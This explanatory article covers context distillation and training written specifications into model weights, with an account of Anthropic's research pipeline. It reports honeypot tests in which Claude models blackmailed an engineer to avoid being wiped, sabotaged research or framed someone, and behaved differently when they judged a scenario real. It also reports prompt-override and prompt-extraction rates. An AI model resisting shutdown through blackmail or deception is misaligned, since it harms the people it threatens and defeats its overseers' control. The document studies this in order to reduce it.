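# Context distillation and specification-conditioned synthetic data: training written guidance into a model's weights

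## Prompts, weights and the idea of training a prompt into a model

Context distillation trains a language model to behave as it would with a given text in its input, even when that text is absent. The text may be a long prompt, a set of example conversations or a document on how the model should act. After training, a developer can leave the text out and still get much of its effect. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic introduced the method in December 2021, and developers now use related techniques that train written guidance into a model's weights.

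### What a prompt does and what fine-tuning does

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. To produce a reply, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats the computation. The probabilities depend on the tokens already in the sequence and on the model's weights, which are millions or billions of numbers set during training. Developers can therefore change a model's replies either by changing the prompt, which is part of the sequence, or by fine-tuning the model, which changes its weights.

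A prompt is the text a model receives before it writes its reply, and a system prompt is one that a developer supplies before the conversation begins. A model trained only to predict internet text may well follow a bare question with another question, because lists of questions are common on the web. If a few sample exchanges with a courteous assistant come before the question, an answer becomes the more likely continuation. Researchers call this in-context learning. The model's weights stay the same, as Dherin, Munn and colleagues point out in *Learning without training* (2025), so removing the sample exchanges restores the original probabilities.

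Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already learned from a large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers supply example inputs and outputs, and training adjusts the weights to make those outputs more probable. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates outputs, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the ones that scored well more probable. Many developers use both. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats supervised tuning on instructions as part of preparing a model for RL. With either method, the change carries over into every later conversation. To undo it, a developer has to train the model again or go back to the earlier weights, whereas an instruction in a prompt can simply be deleted.

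The guidance developers give their models has grown long. A specification is a document that sets out how a model should behave and often why. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, which the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as a target for training and evaluation, "an interface, not an implementation". Anthropic calls its specification a constitution and has its model Claude use it to write training data, including sample conversations and rankings of possible responses. Willison's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) notes that the constitution runs to more than 35,000 tokens, over ten times the length of the published system prompt for Claude Opus 4.5. Before Anthropic published the constitution, a user, Richard Weiss, got Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its values that was not in the system prompt. Anthropic confirmed that it had used the document in training.

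### Fitting P(X) to P(X|C)

Let X be a stretch of text and C a fixed context, such as a prompt. A model assigns X the probability P(X) when there is no context and P(X|C) when C comes before X. Context distillation adjusts the model's weights until P(X) comes close to the original P(X|C). The teacher is the model that has C in its input and supplies the target probabilities. The student is the model being trained, and its input never includes C. The teacher and student often start from the same weights.

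Training needs a number for how far the student is from its target, and the usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over the possible next tokens, it is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) )

where the sum runs over every token x. Each term takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities and weights it by P. The total is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose that only "Yes" and "No" are possible, that the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1, and that the student gives them 0.5 each. With natural logarithms the divergence of teacher from student is 0.9 · ln 1.8 + 0.1 · ln 0.2, or about 0.37. Put the student first and it comes to about 0.51, so the order matters.

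The original loss, the quantity that training drives down, comes from Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*:

L(θ) = KL( p₀(X|C) ‖ pθ(X) )

Here p₀ is the initial model and pθ is the student, with weights θ. The context C stays fixed while X varies over a large corpus. The procedure compares the two distributions at each position in a text and combines the results. Ye, Dong and colleagues pursue the same aim in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), but they put the student first in the divergence and train on text that the student writes. In *RoDeL* (2026), Yan, Mao and colleagues apply the term "context distillation" to documents instead of instructions. The teacher answers questions with a document in its input, and the student has to answer new questions from what it has stored.

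### The experiment of 2021

Anthropic's researchers wanted a general-purpose assistant that was helpful, honest and harmless, and they began by testing how well a prompt alone would work. Two of them wrote the 4,600-word prompt in an ad hoc manner, before any of the evaluations existed, as 14 invented conversations between people and an AI assistant. The text is on GitHub, where jareddk posted it as *HHH Prompt used for instilling helpful, honest behavior in language models*. It opens by describing an assistant that tries to be "helpful, polite, honest, sophisticated, emotionally aware, and humble-but-knowledgeable". In one conversation, a person asks whether salting the water for spaghetti matters, and the assistant eventually suggests a taste test with two pots. In another, a person asks about the Bangladeshi election of June 1996. The assistant recommends Google or Wikipedia, but when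 the person turns out to have no internet access, it gives its best recollection and asks them to check it. None of the conversations shows the assistant refusing a dangerous request, yet the prompted models often avoided harmful behaviour.

The prompt worked, but its invented conversations used up most of the 8,192 tokens the models could take in at a time. Processing these conversations also took computation and memory whenever a model produced text.

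Askell and colleagues gave two reasons against simply fine-tuning on the text of the prompt. The first was that its 14 conversations make a tiny dataset, and heavy training on it could damage the model's other abilities. The second was that fine-tuning on a text C makes a model expect text like C, whereas prompting with C yields the probabilities of what comes after C. Their example was a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model prompted with the list gives very high probability to 64, then 65. A model fine-tuned on the list becomes very confident at continuing a count already begun, but it doesn't learn to open with 64. By the same reasoning, fine-tuning on the invented conversations teaches a model to expect more talk of spaghetti and elections, when the developers wanted it to answer the next question as the assistant would.

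Context distillation was a way to keep the prompt's effect without keeping the prompt in the context. The researchers took passages of existing text, half from generic pretraining data and half from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They labelled the Stack Exchange answers as the assistant's, to stay close to the dialogue format. Before each passage they put the whole prompt and a marker that opens a new human turn, which left room for about 1,500 tokens of the passage. They then ran the teacher, their largest model at 52 billion parameters, over this text without generating new text, and stored its 50 highest log-probabilities at every position. They grouped all other tokens in the vocabulary of about 65,000 into one extra category. They then removed the prompt and fine-tuned models of every size, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, to match those 51 probabilities.

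On many tests, the distilled models did about as well as the prompted ones. To measure toxicity, the researchers had models continue 1,000 sentence openings, half of them toxic, and scored the results with an automated detector. After harmless openings, prompting and distillation both cut toxicity significantly and by similar amounts. After toxic openings, the reduction grew with model size, and the two methods performed similarly in the largest models. Distillation slightly improved the largest models' scores on TruthfulQA, whose questions were designed so that bigger models would do worse. Both methods slightly reduced accuracy on Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

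People who talked to the models slightly preferred the prompted model to the distilled one. Contractors compared replies from two models and chose the more helpful and honest. The distilled model won 46 percent of comparisons against a model of the same size with all 14 sample conversations in its prompt, at both 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. Askell and colleagues called this weak evidence of some degradation. A model with only one sample conversation in its prompt won 44 percent at the smaller size and 47 percent at the larger, so the raters judged it about as good as the distilled model. However, these raters did not distinguish well between models. They preferred the prompted 13-billion-parameter model to the prompted 52-billion one in 45 percent of comparisons, and the researchers attributed that near-tie to the raters' training and incentives.

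Distillation also beat fine-tuning on the prompt's text in a test using about 200 pairs of better and worse responses that the researchers had written. But the advantage shrank considerably when they added back a short prompt of two conversations. This suggests that fine-tuning had taught the model much of the assistant's manner, and that the model lacked a cue to use it. Similarly, in the counting example, the fine-tuned model could count once someone else had started.

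These early results came from 2021 models that had learned only to predict text, so the prompt had to turn them into assistants. Ye and colleagues started from models that already followed instructions and distilled prompts with narrower purposes, such as answering medical questions or classifying harmful content.

### How this differs from ordinary distillation

The term "distillation" comes from an older technique for making models smaller. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Vinyals and Dean trained a small network to reproduce the output probabilities of a large one, or the averaged probabilities of several networks. Those probabilities carry more information than the right answer alone. For example, a network might give a picture of a BMW a very small probability of being a garbage truck and a far smaller probability of being a carrot. The ratio between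 the two is evidence of how the network generalises. On a standard test of handwritten digits, the large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74.

In ordinary distillation, the teacher and student receive the same input but have different weights, whereas in context distillation they can share the same weights and differ only in their input. Ye and colleagues describe a variant in which one set of weights, updated throughout training, serves as both the teacher, which is given the context, and the student, which is not. The 2021 experiment combined ordinary and context distillation. Its formula describes a model learning from its own prompted outputs, but the 52-billion-parameter model taught all the others, so a 3-billion-parameter student was imitating a model that was both larger and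 prompted. Only the results for the largest student isolate the effect of removing the prompt.

### Trained-in and written instructions

If training brought the loss to zero on every possible text, the student without the prompt would give exactly the same probabilities as the teacher with it. In practice, training at best brings the loss near zero on the kinds of text in the training data. There is also a mathematical result on the separate question of whether some change of weights could do exactly what a prompt does.

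It concerns the transformer, the standard design for language models, which consists of a stack of similar blocks. Each block has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a small network that processes the result. Let a be the attention output for some token without the prompt, and a + δ the output with it. Let W be the first weight matrix of the small network. In the simplest case, Dherin and colleagues proved, the prompt has the same effect as adding to W the matrix

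ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

because (W + ΔW)a then equals W(a + δ), which is what the network would have computed with the prompt in place. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, extended the proof to complete models of current design. They confirmed it on small versions of Google's Gemma 3, whose outputs with altered weights and no prompt almost exactly matched those of the originals with the prompt. The catch is that a and δ differ from token to token. Someone has to compute ΔW afresh at every step, with the prompt at hand, so the result gives no finished set of weights to use in the prompt's place.

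A single fixed weight change only approximates the effect of an instruction, and how closely it does so depends on the instruction. Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, fitted one change per instruction to a batch of examples, again on a small Gemma model. For adding or multiplying lists of numbers, the altered model matched the written instruction with 100 percent accuracy. For translating French words into English, accuracy fell from 97.4 percent with the instruction to 92.7 percent with the fixed change, and for naming a country's capital it fell from 79.0 to 47.6 percent. Their fitting method is simple, and ordinary training might find better weights, so these figures are not an upper limit on context distillation.

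A trained-in instruction can also fail to match a written one in conditions the training didn't cover. If a model has absorbed some guidance, putting the text back in its input should change nothing. *When Context Returns* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 14 combinations of model and task. In 8 of them, restoring the text made the distilled model less accurate, changing answers it had got right without the text. A good match on the training text therefore doesn't settle when a trained-in instruction is equivalent to a written one, a question that applies to every method of this kind.

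## Keeping guidance in the prompt, in compressed form or in the weights

A developer with a long specification has to decide where to keep it before deciding how to train on it. The developer can leave the text in the prompt, compress it into a short sequence of learned vectors that the model uses in its place, train it into a small file of extra weights that can be attached and detached, or train it permanently into the model's own weights. These options differ in how much they cost to build and run, and in how easily someone can later read or replace the guidance.

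### Four places for the same text

For every token, a transformer's attention step computes two vectors, a key and a value, which the model uses when it processes later tokens. Because these vectors depend only on that token and the ones before it, software can compute them once for a system prompt that opens many requests, store them in a KV cache, and load them for each new request. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, storing a prompt this way for five minutes costs 1.25 times the ordinary input price. Reading it back costs a tenth of the ordinary price on most models and a fortieth on Claude Fable 5.2. The model still works from the full text, which anyone with access can read and edit. But the text takes up room in the context window, and the cache takes up memory. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model needs 84 gigabytes of memory to answer one question about a text of 128,000 tokens.

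One way to shrink the cache is to train a model to compress prompts. Mu, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens*, put "gist" tokens after each prompt and stopped later tokens from attending to anything before the gist tokens, so information from the prompt could reach the reply only through them. After training on about 105,000 different tasks, the model could compress a new prompt in a single pass, leaving only the gist tokens' keys and values to store. Compression reached 26 to 1, but the prompts averaged only 20 to 26 tokens, so the model was compressing a sentence or two into one token. This cut computation by up to 40 percent but running time by only 4.2 percent. On unseen prompts similar to the training data, an AI judge rated the compressed LLaMA-7B about equal to an uncompressed one, with a win rate of 49.7 percent. On prompts written by people, the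 rate fell to 45.8 percent for LLaMA-7B and 42.5 percent for a second model, FLAN-T5-XXL. A specification thousands of tokens long and full of exceptions is much harder to compress.

Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025), in *Cartridges*, use far more computation for each text. They freeze the model and train a small KV cache, called a cartridge, starting from the keys and values of the text's opening tokens. The model generates conversations about chunks of the text, and context distillation on these conversations updates only the cache. When they instead trained the cache to predict the text itself, the model could recite the document but did badly on other kinds of question. On documents of 100,000 to 484,000 tokens, the distilled caches matched the full text's results with 38.6 times less memory, and a server could produce 26.4 times as many tokens per second. Training a cartridge for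 an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 30 minutes on eight H100 chips, and ordinary serving software can load it like any stored prompt. The tests used only questions about documents and translation from a textbook, so they don't show whether a cartridge could hold rules of behaviour.

An adapter is a separate set of weights that modifies a frozen model. The usual kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the adapter has rank 16, W has about 16.8 million numbers and the adapter has about 131,000. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly.

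*Context Distillation as Latent Memory Management* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) distills each document into its own adapter. The system finds the adapters whose documents best resemble a question, tries them out, and switches the chosen one off if the model's first token is too uncertain. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, Qwen2.5-7B scored 85.4 with the right document in its prompt, 57.0 with the right adapter and 22.0 with neither. It scored about 46.6 when the system had to find the adapter itself. Methods that wrote every document into a single adapter, one after another, scored below 2. With an adapter always on, a smaller Qwen model's accuracy on unrelated common-sense questions fell from 47.8 to 37.3 percent. Letting the system switch the adapter off brought accuracy back to 45.6 percent.

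The last option is to change the main weights, either by permanently adding BA to W or by fine-tuning W itself. The guidance then needs no extra compute or special software at run time, but it affects every request, including unrelated ones. Eyuboglu and colleagues saw a side effect of this kind when they stored a textbook in LoRA adapters of increasing size. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell from 54.7 to 45.3 percent, while with cartridges it fell only to 54.3 percent. A developer can at least detach an adapter that causes such a drop.

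| Where the guidance lives | To build | To run | To replace | To inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text in the prompt, cached | Write the text | Cached price on every request, plus room in the context window | Edit the text | Read it |
| Gist tokens | Train the model once for all prompts | A token or so per request | Compress the new text in one pass | Test the model's behaviour |
| Cartridge | Generate conversations and train a cache for each text | A small cache | Train another | Test the model's behaviour |
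| Adapter | Generate data and train an adapter for each text | Little, with software that can switch adapters | Train another, or detach it | Compare behaviour with it on and off |
| Main weights | Generate data and train the model | Nothing extra | Train again, which can be difficult, or go back to older weights | Test the model's behaviour |

Everything in the table except the written text works with only one model. Thinking Machines, a company that offers fine-tuning, retired 19 models on one day in June 2026, and customers can no longer train or run them on its platform. A developer can reuse a prompt with the next model but should test it again.

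### When training pays for itself

A 4,000-token prompt sent with a million requests adds up to 4 billion input tokens. OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, gives gpt-6.1-sol's price as $2.00 per million input tokens, or $0.10 if cached. The prompt would cost $8,000 without caching and $400 with it. Writing it to the cache for half an hour costs one cent, so rewriting it every half-hour for a month would add about $14. On Claude Fable 5.2, the same prompt would cost $32,000 uncached and $800 cached.

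Training pays when the number of requests, N, satisfies

N > F / (L · p · k − d)

F is the one-off cost of generating data, training and testing. L is the prompt's length in tokens, and p is the ordinary price per input token. The factor k is the fraction of that price the developer pays, which is 1 without caching and 0.05 for gpt-6.1-sol when every request hits the cache. The trained model may also cost more to run, and d is that extra cost per request. If d is as large as the saving from removing the prompt, the developer never recovers F.

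OpenAI has closed its fine-tuning service to new customers, so they can't train gpt-6.1-sol, and an open-weight model makes a better example. Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* lists these prices per million tokens for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B: $0.33 for input, $0.066 for cached input, $0.84 for output and $0.737 for training. Suppose the developer has the prompted model write 10,000 replies of 800 tokens each, to questions of 200 tokens, and then trains an adapter on them for three passes. Generation costs about $10 and training about $22. If the trained model costs no more to run, the developer recovers the $32 after about 24,000 requests without caching, or 122,000 with it.

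Those figures leave out people's time, which will usually be the larger cost. If writing test cases, checking the data and comparing the models costs $10,000 in labor, the break-even point rises to 7.6 million requests without caching and 38 million with it. A small surcharge on the trained model can also eliminate the saving. At gpt-6.1-sol's prices, reading a cached 4,000-token prompt costs 0.04 cents and writing a 500-token reply costs 0.5 cents, so an 8 percent increase in the output price would be enough.

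Caching has therefore removed much of the financial reason for distilling a prompt of ordinary length. The other reason in 2021 was to save space in the context window, but a 4,000-token prompt takes up only 0.4 percent of the million tokens that most of Anthropic's recent models accept. Very long texts are still expensive at high volume. A 35,000-token document, about the size of Anthropic's constitution, would cost $7,000 per million requests on Fable 5.2 if it were always read from the cache, and $280,000 if it never were.

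### Storing facts and storing behaviour

Much of the evidence on distilled text concerns whether a model has learned the facts in a document rather than whether it follows a specification. Kujanpää, Marttinen and colleagues (2024) apply distillation to facts in *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation*, noting that earlier researchers had used it mainly for style and instructions. Their model writes questions and answers about a set of passages, and a copy of it with a LoRA adapter is the student.

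Llama-3-8B answered about 20 percent of questions about Amazon reviews correctly before distillation and 86.1 percent after it. Ordinary fine-tuning on written answers reached 75.9 percent, and retrieval, in which software looks up relevant passages and puts them in the prompt, reached 86.3 percent. Training on about 200 passages took 24 hours on one graphics processor. It also lowered the model's average score on six subjects of the MMLU-Pro exam from 38.3 to 34.0 percent. When the researchers mixed in unrelated instructions and penalised the student for changing its old responses to them, the average rose back to 37.2 percent, with little loss of the new knowledge.

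Rules about behaviour are harder to train and retrieve than facts. A fact is relevant to a few questions, so a developer can write training questions about it and check the answers, and retrieval can fetch the passage when a question needs it. A rule such as "admit when you are unsure" applies to almost any request, including many that share no words with the rule. Retrieval would often miss it, so the rule has to be in every prompt or in the weights. The case for training is therefore stronger for behaviour than for facts, but the result is also harder to check.

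When Kujanpää and colleagues replaced the 8-billion-parameter teacher with a 70-billion-parameter one from the same family, the student did worse on three of the four sets of passages. They suggest that its training went into copying the larger model's style of answering instead of learning the facts. Someone distilling a specification, however, may want the student to learn that style, so a good score on facts is weak evidence about behaviour in either direction.

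### Reading the rules at run time

Another approach is to train a model to apply whatever rules it finds in its input. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes two open-weight models trained this way. A platform supplies its own content policy, and the model reasons from it to label a post or message. In OpenAI's internal test, the models received several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if the labels under all of them were right. The larger safeguard model scored 46.3 percent, compared with 43.2 for gpt-5-thinking, a general model, and 32.5 for gpt-oss-120b, the model it was trained from. The training helped a good deal, but it taught the model how to apply a policy, and the policy itself stayed in the prompt. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules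 on the Fly* reports that this lets platforms change their rules in hours instead of weeks.

OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform its reasoning model, and that reasoning about every item is slow and expensive. The company therefore runs smaller, faster classifiers first to choose which content the reasoning model should check. In the experiments in *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025), free-form reasoning added 170.7 percent to the response time of models that screen content, and limiting the reasoning to one sentence cut the increase to 34.9 percent.

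Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Boundaries*, tested Align3, a method in which the model first reasons about how to satisfy the rules on helpful behaviour, then revises its plan against the safety rules, and checks everything before answering. Their benchmark has 1,500 requests in five settings, such as children's stories and travel planning, each with about 20 rules in the prompt. A reply that breaks any safety rule scores zero. Any other reply scores 0.3 plus 0.7 times the share of relevant behaviour rules it follows. Qwen3-14B averaged 51.0 percent without reasoning, 57.3 with its normal reasoning and 62.9 with Align3. A rival method that redrafted the answer 15 times reached 58.0 and used about 37,600 tokens per request, compared with about 1,800 for Align3.

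Zhang and colleagues argue that retraining is too costly when rules differ between settings and keep changing. On the benchmark they used, two models that other researchers had trained for safety followed the safety rules in 84 and 89 percent of replies but followed only about 37 percent of the behaviour rules, partly because they refused so often. This isn't a fair test of distillation because nobody had trained those models on the benchmark's rules.

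Reasoning about guidance also costs more than reading it. Align3 used about 890 more tokens per request than Qwen3-14B did without reasoning. At gpt-6.1-sol's output price, those tokens would cost nearly 0.9 cents, more than twenty times the cost of reading a cached 4,000-token prompt. A developer worried about the running cost of guidance should probably consider reducing the reasoning before shortening the prompt.

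### Reasons other than cost

Another common argument for training is that models follow a prompt less closely in long conversations, as thousands of tokens of other text accumulate after the instructions. This is plausible, but the studies above can't confirm it, because Mu, Eyuboglu, Kujanpää, Zhang and their colleagues all scored replies to single requests. The nearest evidence is from Zheng and colleagues, who also tested ordinary retrieval. On questions about long stories, Qwen2.5-7B scored 47.4 with three retrieved documents and 35.6 with five. On SQuAD, the extra documents made almost no difference. Adding text to the input can therefore sometimes hurt a small model, but this doesn't show that instructions fade over fifty turns of conversation. Trained guidance might fade too, since a long conversation shifts the model's probabilities wherever the guidance is stored. A useful test would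 compare prompted and trained versions of the same model at the first reply and the fiftieth.

Users can also talk a model out of following its prompt, or trick it into revealing the prompt. In OpenAI's tests on gpt-oss-120b, hostile user messages overrode an instruction in the system message 22 percent of the time and extracted the system prompt 17 percent of the time. OpenAI didn't run the same tests with the instructions trained in, though researchers on character training have made that comparison for personality traits. Training doesn't guarantee secrecy either, since Richard Weiss recovered a trained-in document from Claude Opus 4.5.

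The clearest reason to train guidance into the weights is that a developer doesn't always control the input. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without a system prompt, and then only guidance in the weights has an effect, at least until that person fine-tunes it away. A company that serves its own model can train in the broad guidance it expects to keep and leave details that change from month to month in the prompt, where it can correct a mistake by editing a sentence.

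## Generating responses with the specification present, then removing it

To train guidance into a model, a developer needs examples of a model following it. The easiest way to get them is to put the guidance in a model's prompt and save the responses. In the 2021 experiment, the prompted teacher only scored existing text. When developers use specifications, the teacher writes new responses, and the developer deletes the guidance from the input before fine-tuning the student on those responses.

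According to Anthropic, Claude uses its constitution to write sample conversations, responses in line with its values, and material that helps a model learn the document, and also to rank responses. This use has influenced how Anthropic writes the constitution. An earlier version was a list of standalone principles, but the current one explains the reasons for most of its guidance, because Anthropic expects a model that knows the reasons to better handle situations that no rule covers.

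### One clause, step by step

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe in *Teaching Claude Why* how they made one set of such conversations and responses. This invented clause from a workplace assistant's specification illustrates each step: "When a record that other people rely on has a gap or a mistake, help the user correct it openly, and never help make up entries. People who weren't there will use the record to decide what is safe."

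The developer begins by splitting the specification into pieces small enough to build scenarios around. Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude the constitution and a summary of the behaviour that worried them, which was a willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests. Claude listed the relevant principles in the constitution, then several types of prompt for each principle, then a scenario for each type. This produces variety, since thirty principles with ten types each would give 300 different scenarios. For the clause on records, the types might include a student's lab notebook, a hospital drug chart and a factory's temperature log.

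A scenario should be hard enough that the clause affects the response. Kutasov and colleagues wanted problems with moderately high stakes, in which the user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. In the factory case, the thermometer in a dairy's cold store might have failed for three hours overnight, and the buyer wants a complete log before the truck leaves. Making up three readings would be easy, and because the milk is almost certainly fine, it would probably hurt nobody.

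The model then turns the scenario into a system prompt and a user message. First drafts tend to sound artificial. One might begin "Hi there, I'm Sarah, a quality supervisor with fifteen years' experience" and go on to describe the cold store in tidy paragraphs. Kutasov and colleagues therefore sampled a trial response and had Claude review it together with the scenario and the prompt, then rewrite the prompt. They warned Claude against users who introduce themselves by name or explain more than a real person would, and against system prompts that claim the model has tools or information it can see it lacks. A model given such a system prompt often spends its response disputing the premise, so the trial response helps reveal the problem. After the rewrite, the supervisor's message might be "cold store thermometer died 1 to 4 last night, truck goes at noon and buyer wants the full log. milk's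 fine, it was 3 degrees before and after. what do i put in the gap".

Now the developer adds the clause to the system prompt and samples a response. Kutasov and colleagues call this a system prompt injection. The model might reply that its guidelines don't allow it to invent readings and that the supervisor should tell a manager. This reply follows the clause, but it gives the supervisor little help and mentions guidelines that won't be in the student's prompt.

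A new instance of the model then reads the whole conversation alongside the clause and rewrites the response. It might tell the supervisor to leave the three hours blank, note when the thermometer failed and what it showed before and after, measure the milk's temperature now, and call the buyer before noon. It would also explain in its own words that the buyer can decide what to do about a gap but can't judge a number nobody measured.

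A judge model then filters the responses by comparing each one with the clause. It rejects, for example, a response that suggests writing "3 degrees" in the gap. Google DeepMind has a similar pipeline.

Finally, the developer deletes the clause and fine-tunes the student. Let x be the conversation up to the response, without the clause, and let y be the rewritten response. The loss is

L(θ) = − Σ log pθ( yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁ )

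where the sum runs over the tokens of the response. The clause influenced the wording of y but appears nowhere in the loss. If the developer trained on the teacher's unedited samples, this loss would draw the student towards the prompted teacher's probabilities, as in context distillation, although each example shows only the token the teacher happened to pick. Rewriting and filtering change the target. The student then learns from the output of the whole pipeline, which can be better than anything the prompted teacher would write in one attempt.

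Kutasov and colleagues published one of their finished training examples, chosen at random. A security architect for a power grid asks whether to let automated defences act without human approval on more than 10 percent of the network. The existing limit dates from an incident in which an automated response cut power to 47,000 customers. Claude declines to name a new figure, suggests ways to speed up approval, and explains why a decision with such consequences belongs to the operators, executives and perhaps regulators. The researchers removed only the text from the constitution and left in the system prompt, which asks for expert analysis that keeps human oversight in mind.

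Much of this procedure appeared in *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023). The researchers put 16 principles and five worked examples in the prompt of LLaMA-65B, a model trained only to predict text. For each question, the model wrote "internal thoughts" about which principles applied and then answered. The researchers then deleted the principles, examples and thoughts, and fine-tuned the model on the answers alone, a step they called principle engraving. On a test of picking the more helpful, honest or harmless of two replies, the fine-tuned model scored 85 percent, compared with 77 percent for the original. The researchers also reported that it did better on such tests than the prompted model. Anthropic's pipeline instead keeps an explanation in the response, and the company's experiments suggest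 that this matters.

### The honeypot experiments

Anthropic developed the pipeline after its models failed a set of honeypot tests, which are invented scenarios that give a model an opportunity and a motive to act unethically. In one, a model reading a company's emails learns that it is about to be wiped and that the man responsible is having an affair. The model can threaten to expose him. *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same research, reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96 percent of trials.

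Kutasov and colleagues worked mostly with a different model, Claude Sonnet 4, and averaged results from three tests: blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 percent of the time. The researchers first had Claude invent tens of thousands of scenarios much like the tests, sampled responses, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which, according to a judge model, the assistant had not misbehaved. Fine-tuning on these 30 million tokens lowered the rate only to 15 percent. The result was even worse when they selected transcripts with the preference model, which scores responses during RL.

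They then sampled new responses with a values prompt, which they removed before training. They compared several prompts, covering deference to humans, transparency, social norms, honesty, uncertainty and unjust rules. The best was a paragraph that combined these themes, and training on the responses it produced reduced the rate to about 3 percent. Anthropic's shorter account attributes this result to rewriting the responses, but the longer one shows that the difference came from the prompt used during sampling. The researchers also cut every dataset to 8,000 transcripts and got similar results, so the number of examples doesn't explain the gap.

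The assistant resists temptation in both datasets, but it writes about the choice differently. In a transcript made without the values prompt, an assistant that diagnoses damaged boat propellers analyses its goals at length and rejects sabotage of a rival system in one sentence. In a transcript made with the prompt, an assistant under pressure to falsify performance data lists its obligations and plans to object through proper channels. It also writes "I am explicitly opposed to deception", which closely follows the wording of the prompt. Because the prompt is removed before training, the student is trained on this sentence as the assistant's own description of itself. That may be useful when the sentence states a value, but a phrase such as "my guidelines don't allow it" would teach the student to cite a document that isn't in its context.

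When the training scenarios are this close to the tests, a good score may show only that the model has learned to handle the tests. The researchers therefore used the pipeline described above to build the "difficult advice" dataset. In these conversations the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice, unlike in the honeypots, where the assistant has to act on a dilemma of its own. Training on 3 million tokens of advice worked as well as training on about 85 million tokens of honeypot data.

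| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misbehaviour on honeypot tests |
|---|---|
| No additional training | 22% |
| Honeypots, filtered for good actions (about 30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Honeypots, sampled with a values prompt (about 30 million tokens) | about 3% |
| Honeypots, sampled with a values prompt (about 85 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Difficult advice, full pipeline (3 million tokens) | about 1% |
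| Difficult advice, without rewriting the user's prompt | 2% |
| Difficult advice, without rewriting the response | 19% |

Kutasov and colleagues also compared models on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of situations than the honeypots. The model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour. The released model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on synthetic honeypots, almost never resorted to blackmail. However, in situations far from that training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such honeypots.

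Variety in the surrounding prompt also helped. In a separate experiment with RL, the researchers took ordinary chats containing harmful requests, left the user's message unchanged, and added longer system prompts and descriptions of tools the model didn't need. Mixing these with the plain chats produced a small but significant increase in how fast scores on the honeypot tests improved. A developer writing scenarios for the records clause could do the same with little extra work, by giving the dairy's assistant access to a calendar it doesn't need.

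### Reasons and actions

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that a model learns more from seeing why an action is right than from seeing the action alone. The advice data is good evidence for this because it never shows an assistant choosing between blackmail and being shut down. The student can't copy the right action, so it has to learn something more general about weighing such choices. After this training, a model in the test about Kyle's affair considers five options. It rejects blackmail as a betrayal of ethical principles, adds that "the integrity with which I pursue goals matters," and accepts the shutdown.

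The comparison between 15 and 3 percent is harder to interpret, because a second explanation fits it. The filtered responses came from the model itself, which already behaved well most of the time. If it resisted in 78 percent of the training scenarios, as it did in the tests, then keeping only its good responses gives a target distribution whose KL divergence from the model's own is −ln 0.78, or about 0.25. That figure covers an entire response, often hundreds of tokens long, whereas a single token in the earlier yes-or-no example had a divergence of 0.37. Matching the filtered data therefore required very little change to the model. Responses sampled with a values prompt were further from what the model would have written unprompted, so training on them could change it more, whether or not the reasons in them mattered. Kutasov and colleagues don't report a test that would separate the two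 explanations, such as removing the reasons from those responses and training on what remains.

The importance of the final rewrite is also puzzling, because the first responses in the advice data came from a model that already had part of the constitution in its prompt. Training on them unedited still left the rate at 19 percent, close to where it started. With honeypot data, a values prompt had been enough to lower the rate to about 3 percent without rewriting. The honeypot set was about ten times larger and much closer to the tests, which may explain the difference. For a developer starting with a small dataset, the practical lesson is to check and rewrite the responses before polishing the users' messages.

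All these results come from one company's models, mainly its Sonnet and Haiku classes, with extended thinking switched off. Several scores are also too close to zero to rank the methods. The difference between 2 percent without the prompt rewrite and about 1 percent with it is within the margin of error. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test, so it can no longer detect improvement. Models may also act differently when they take a scenario to be a test. In the original study, Anthropic found that a model misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real.

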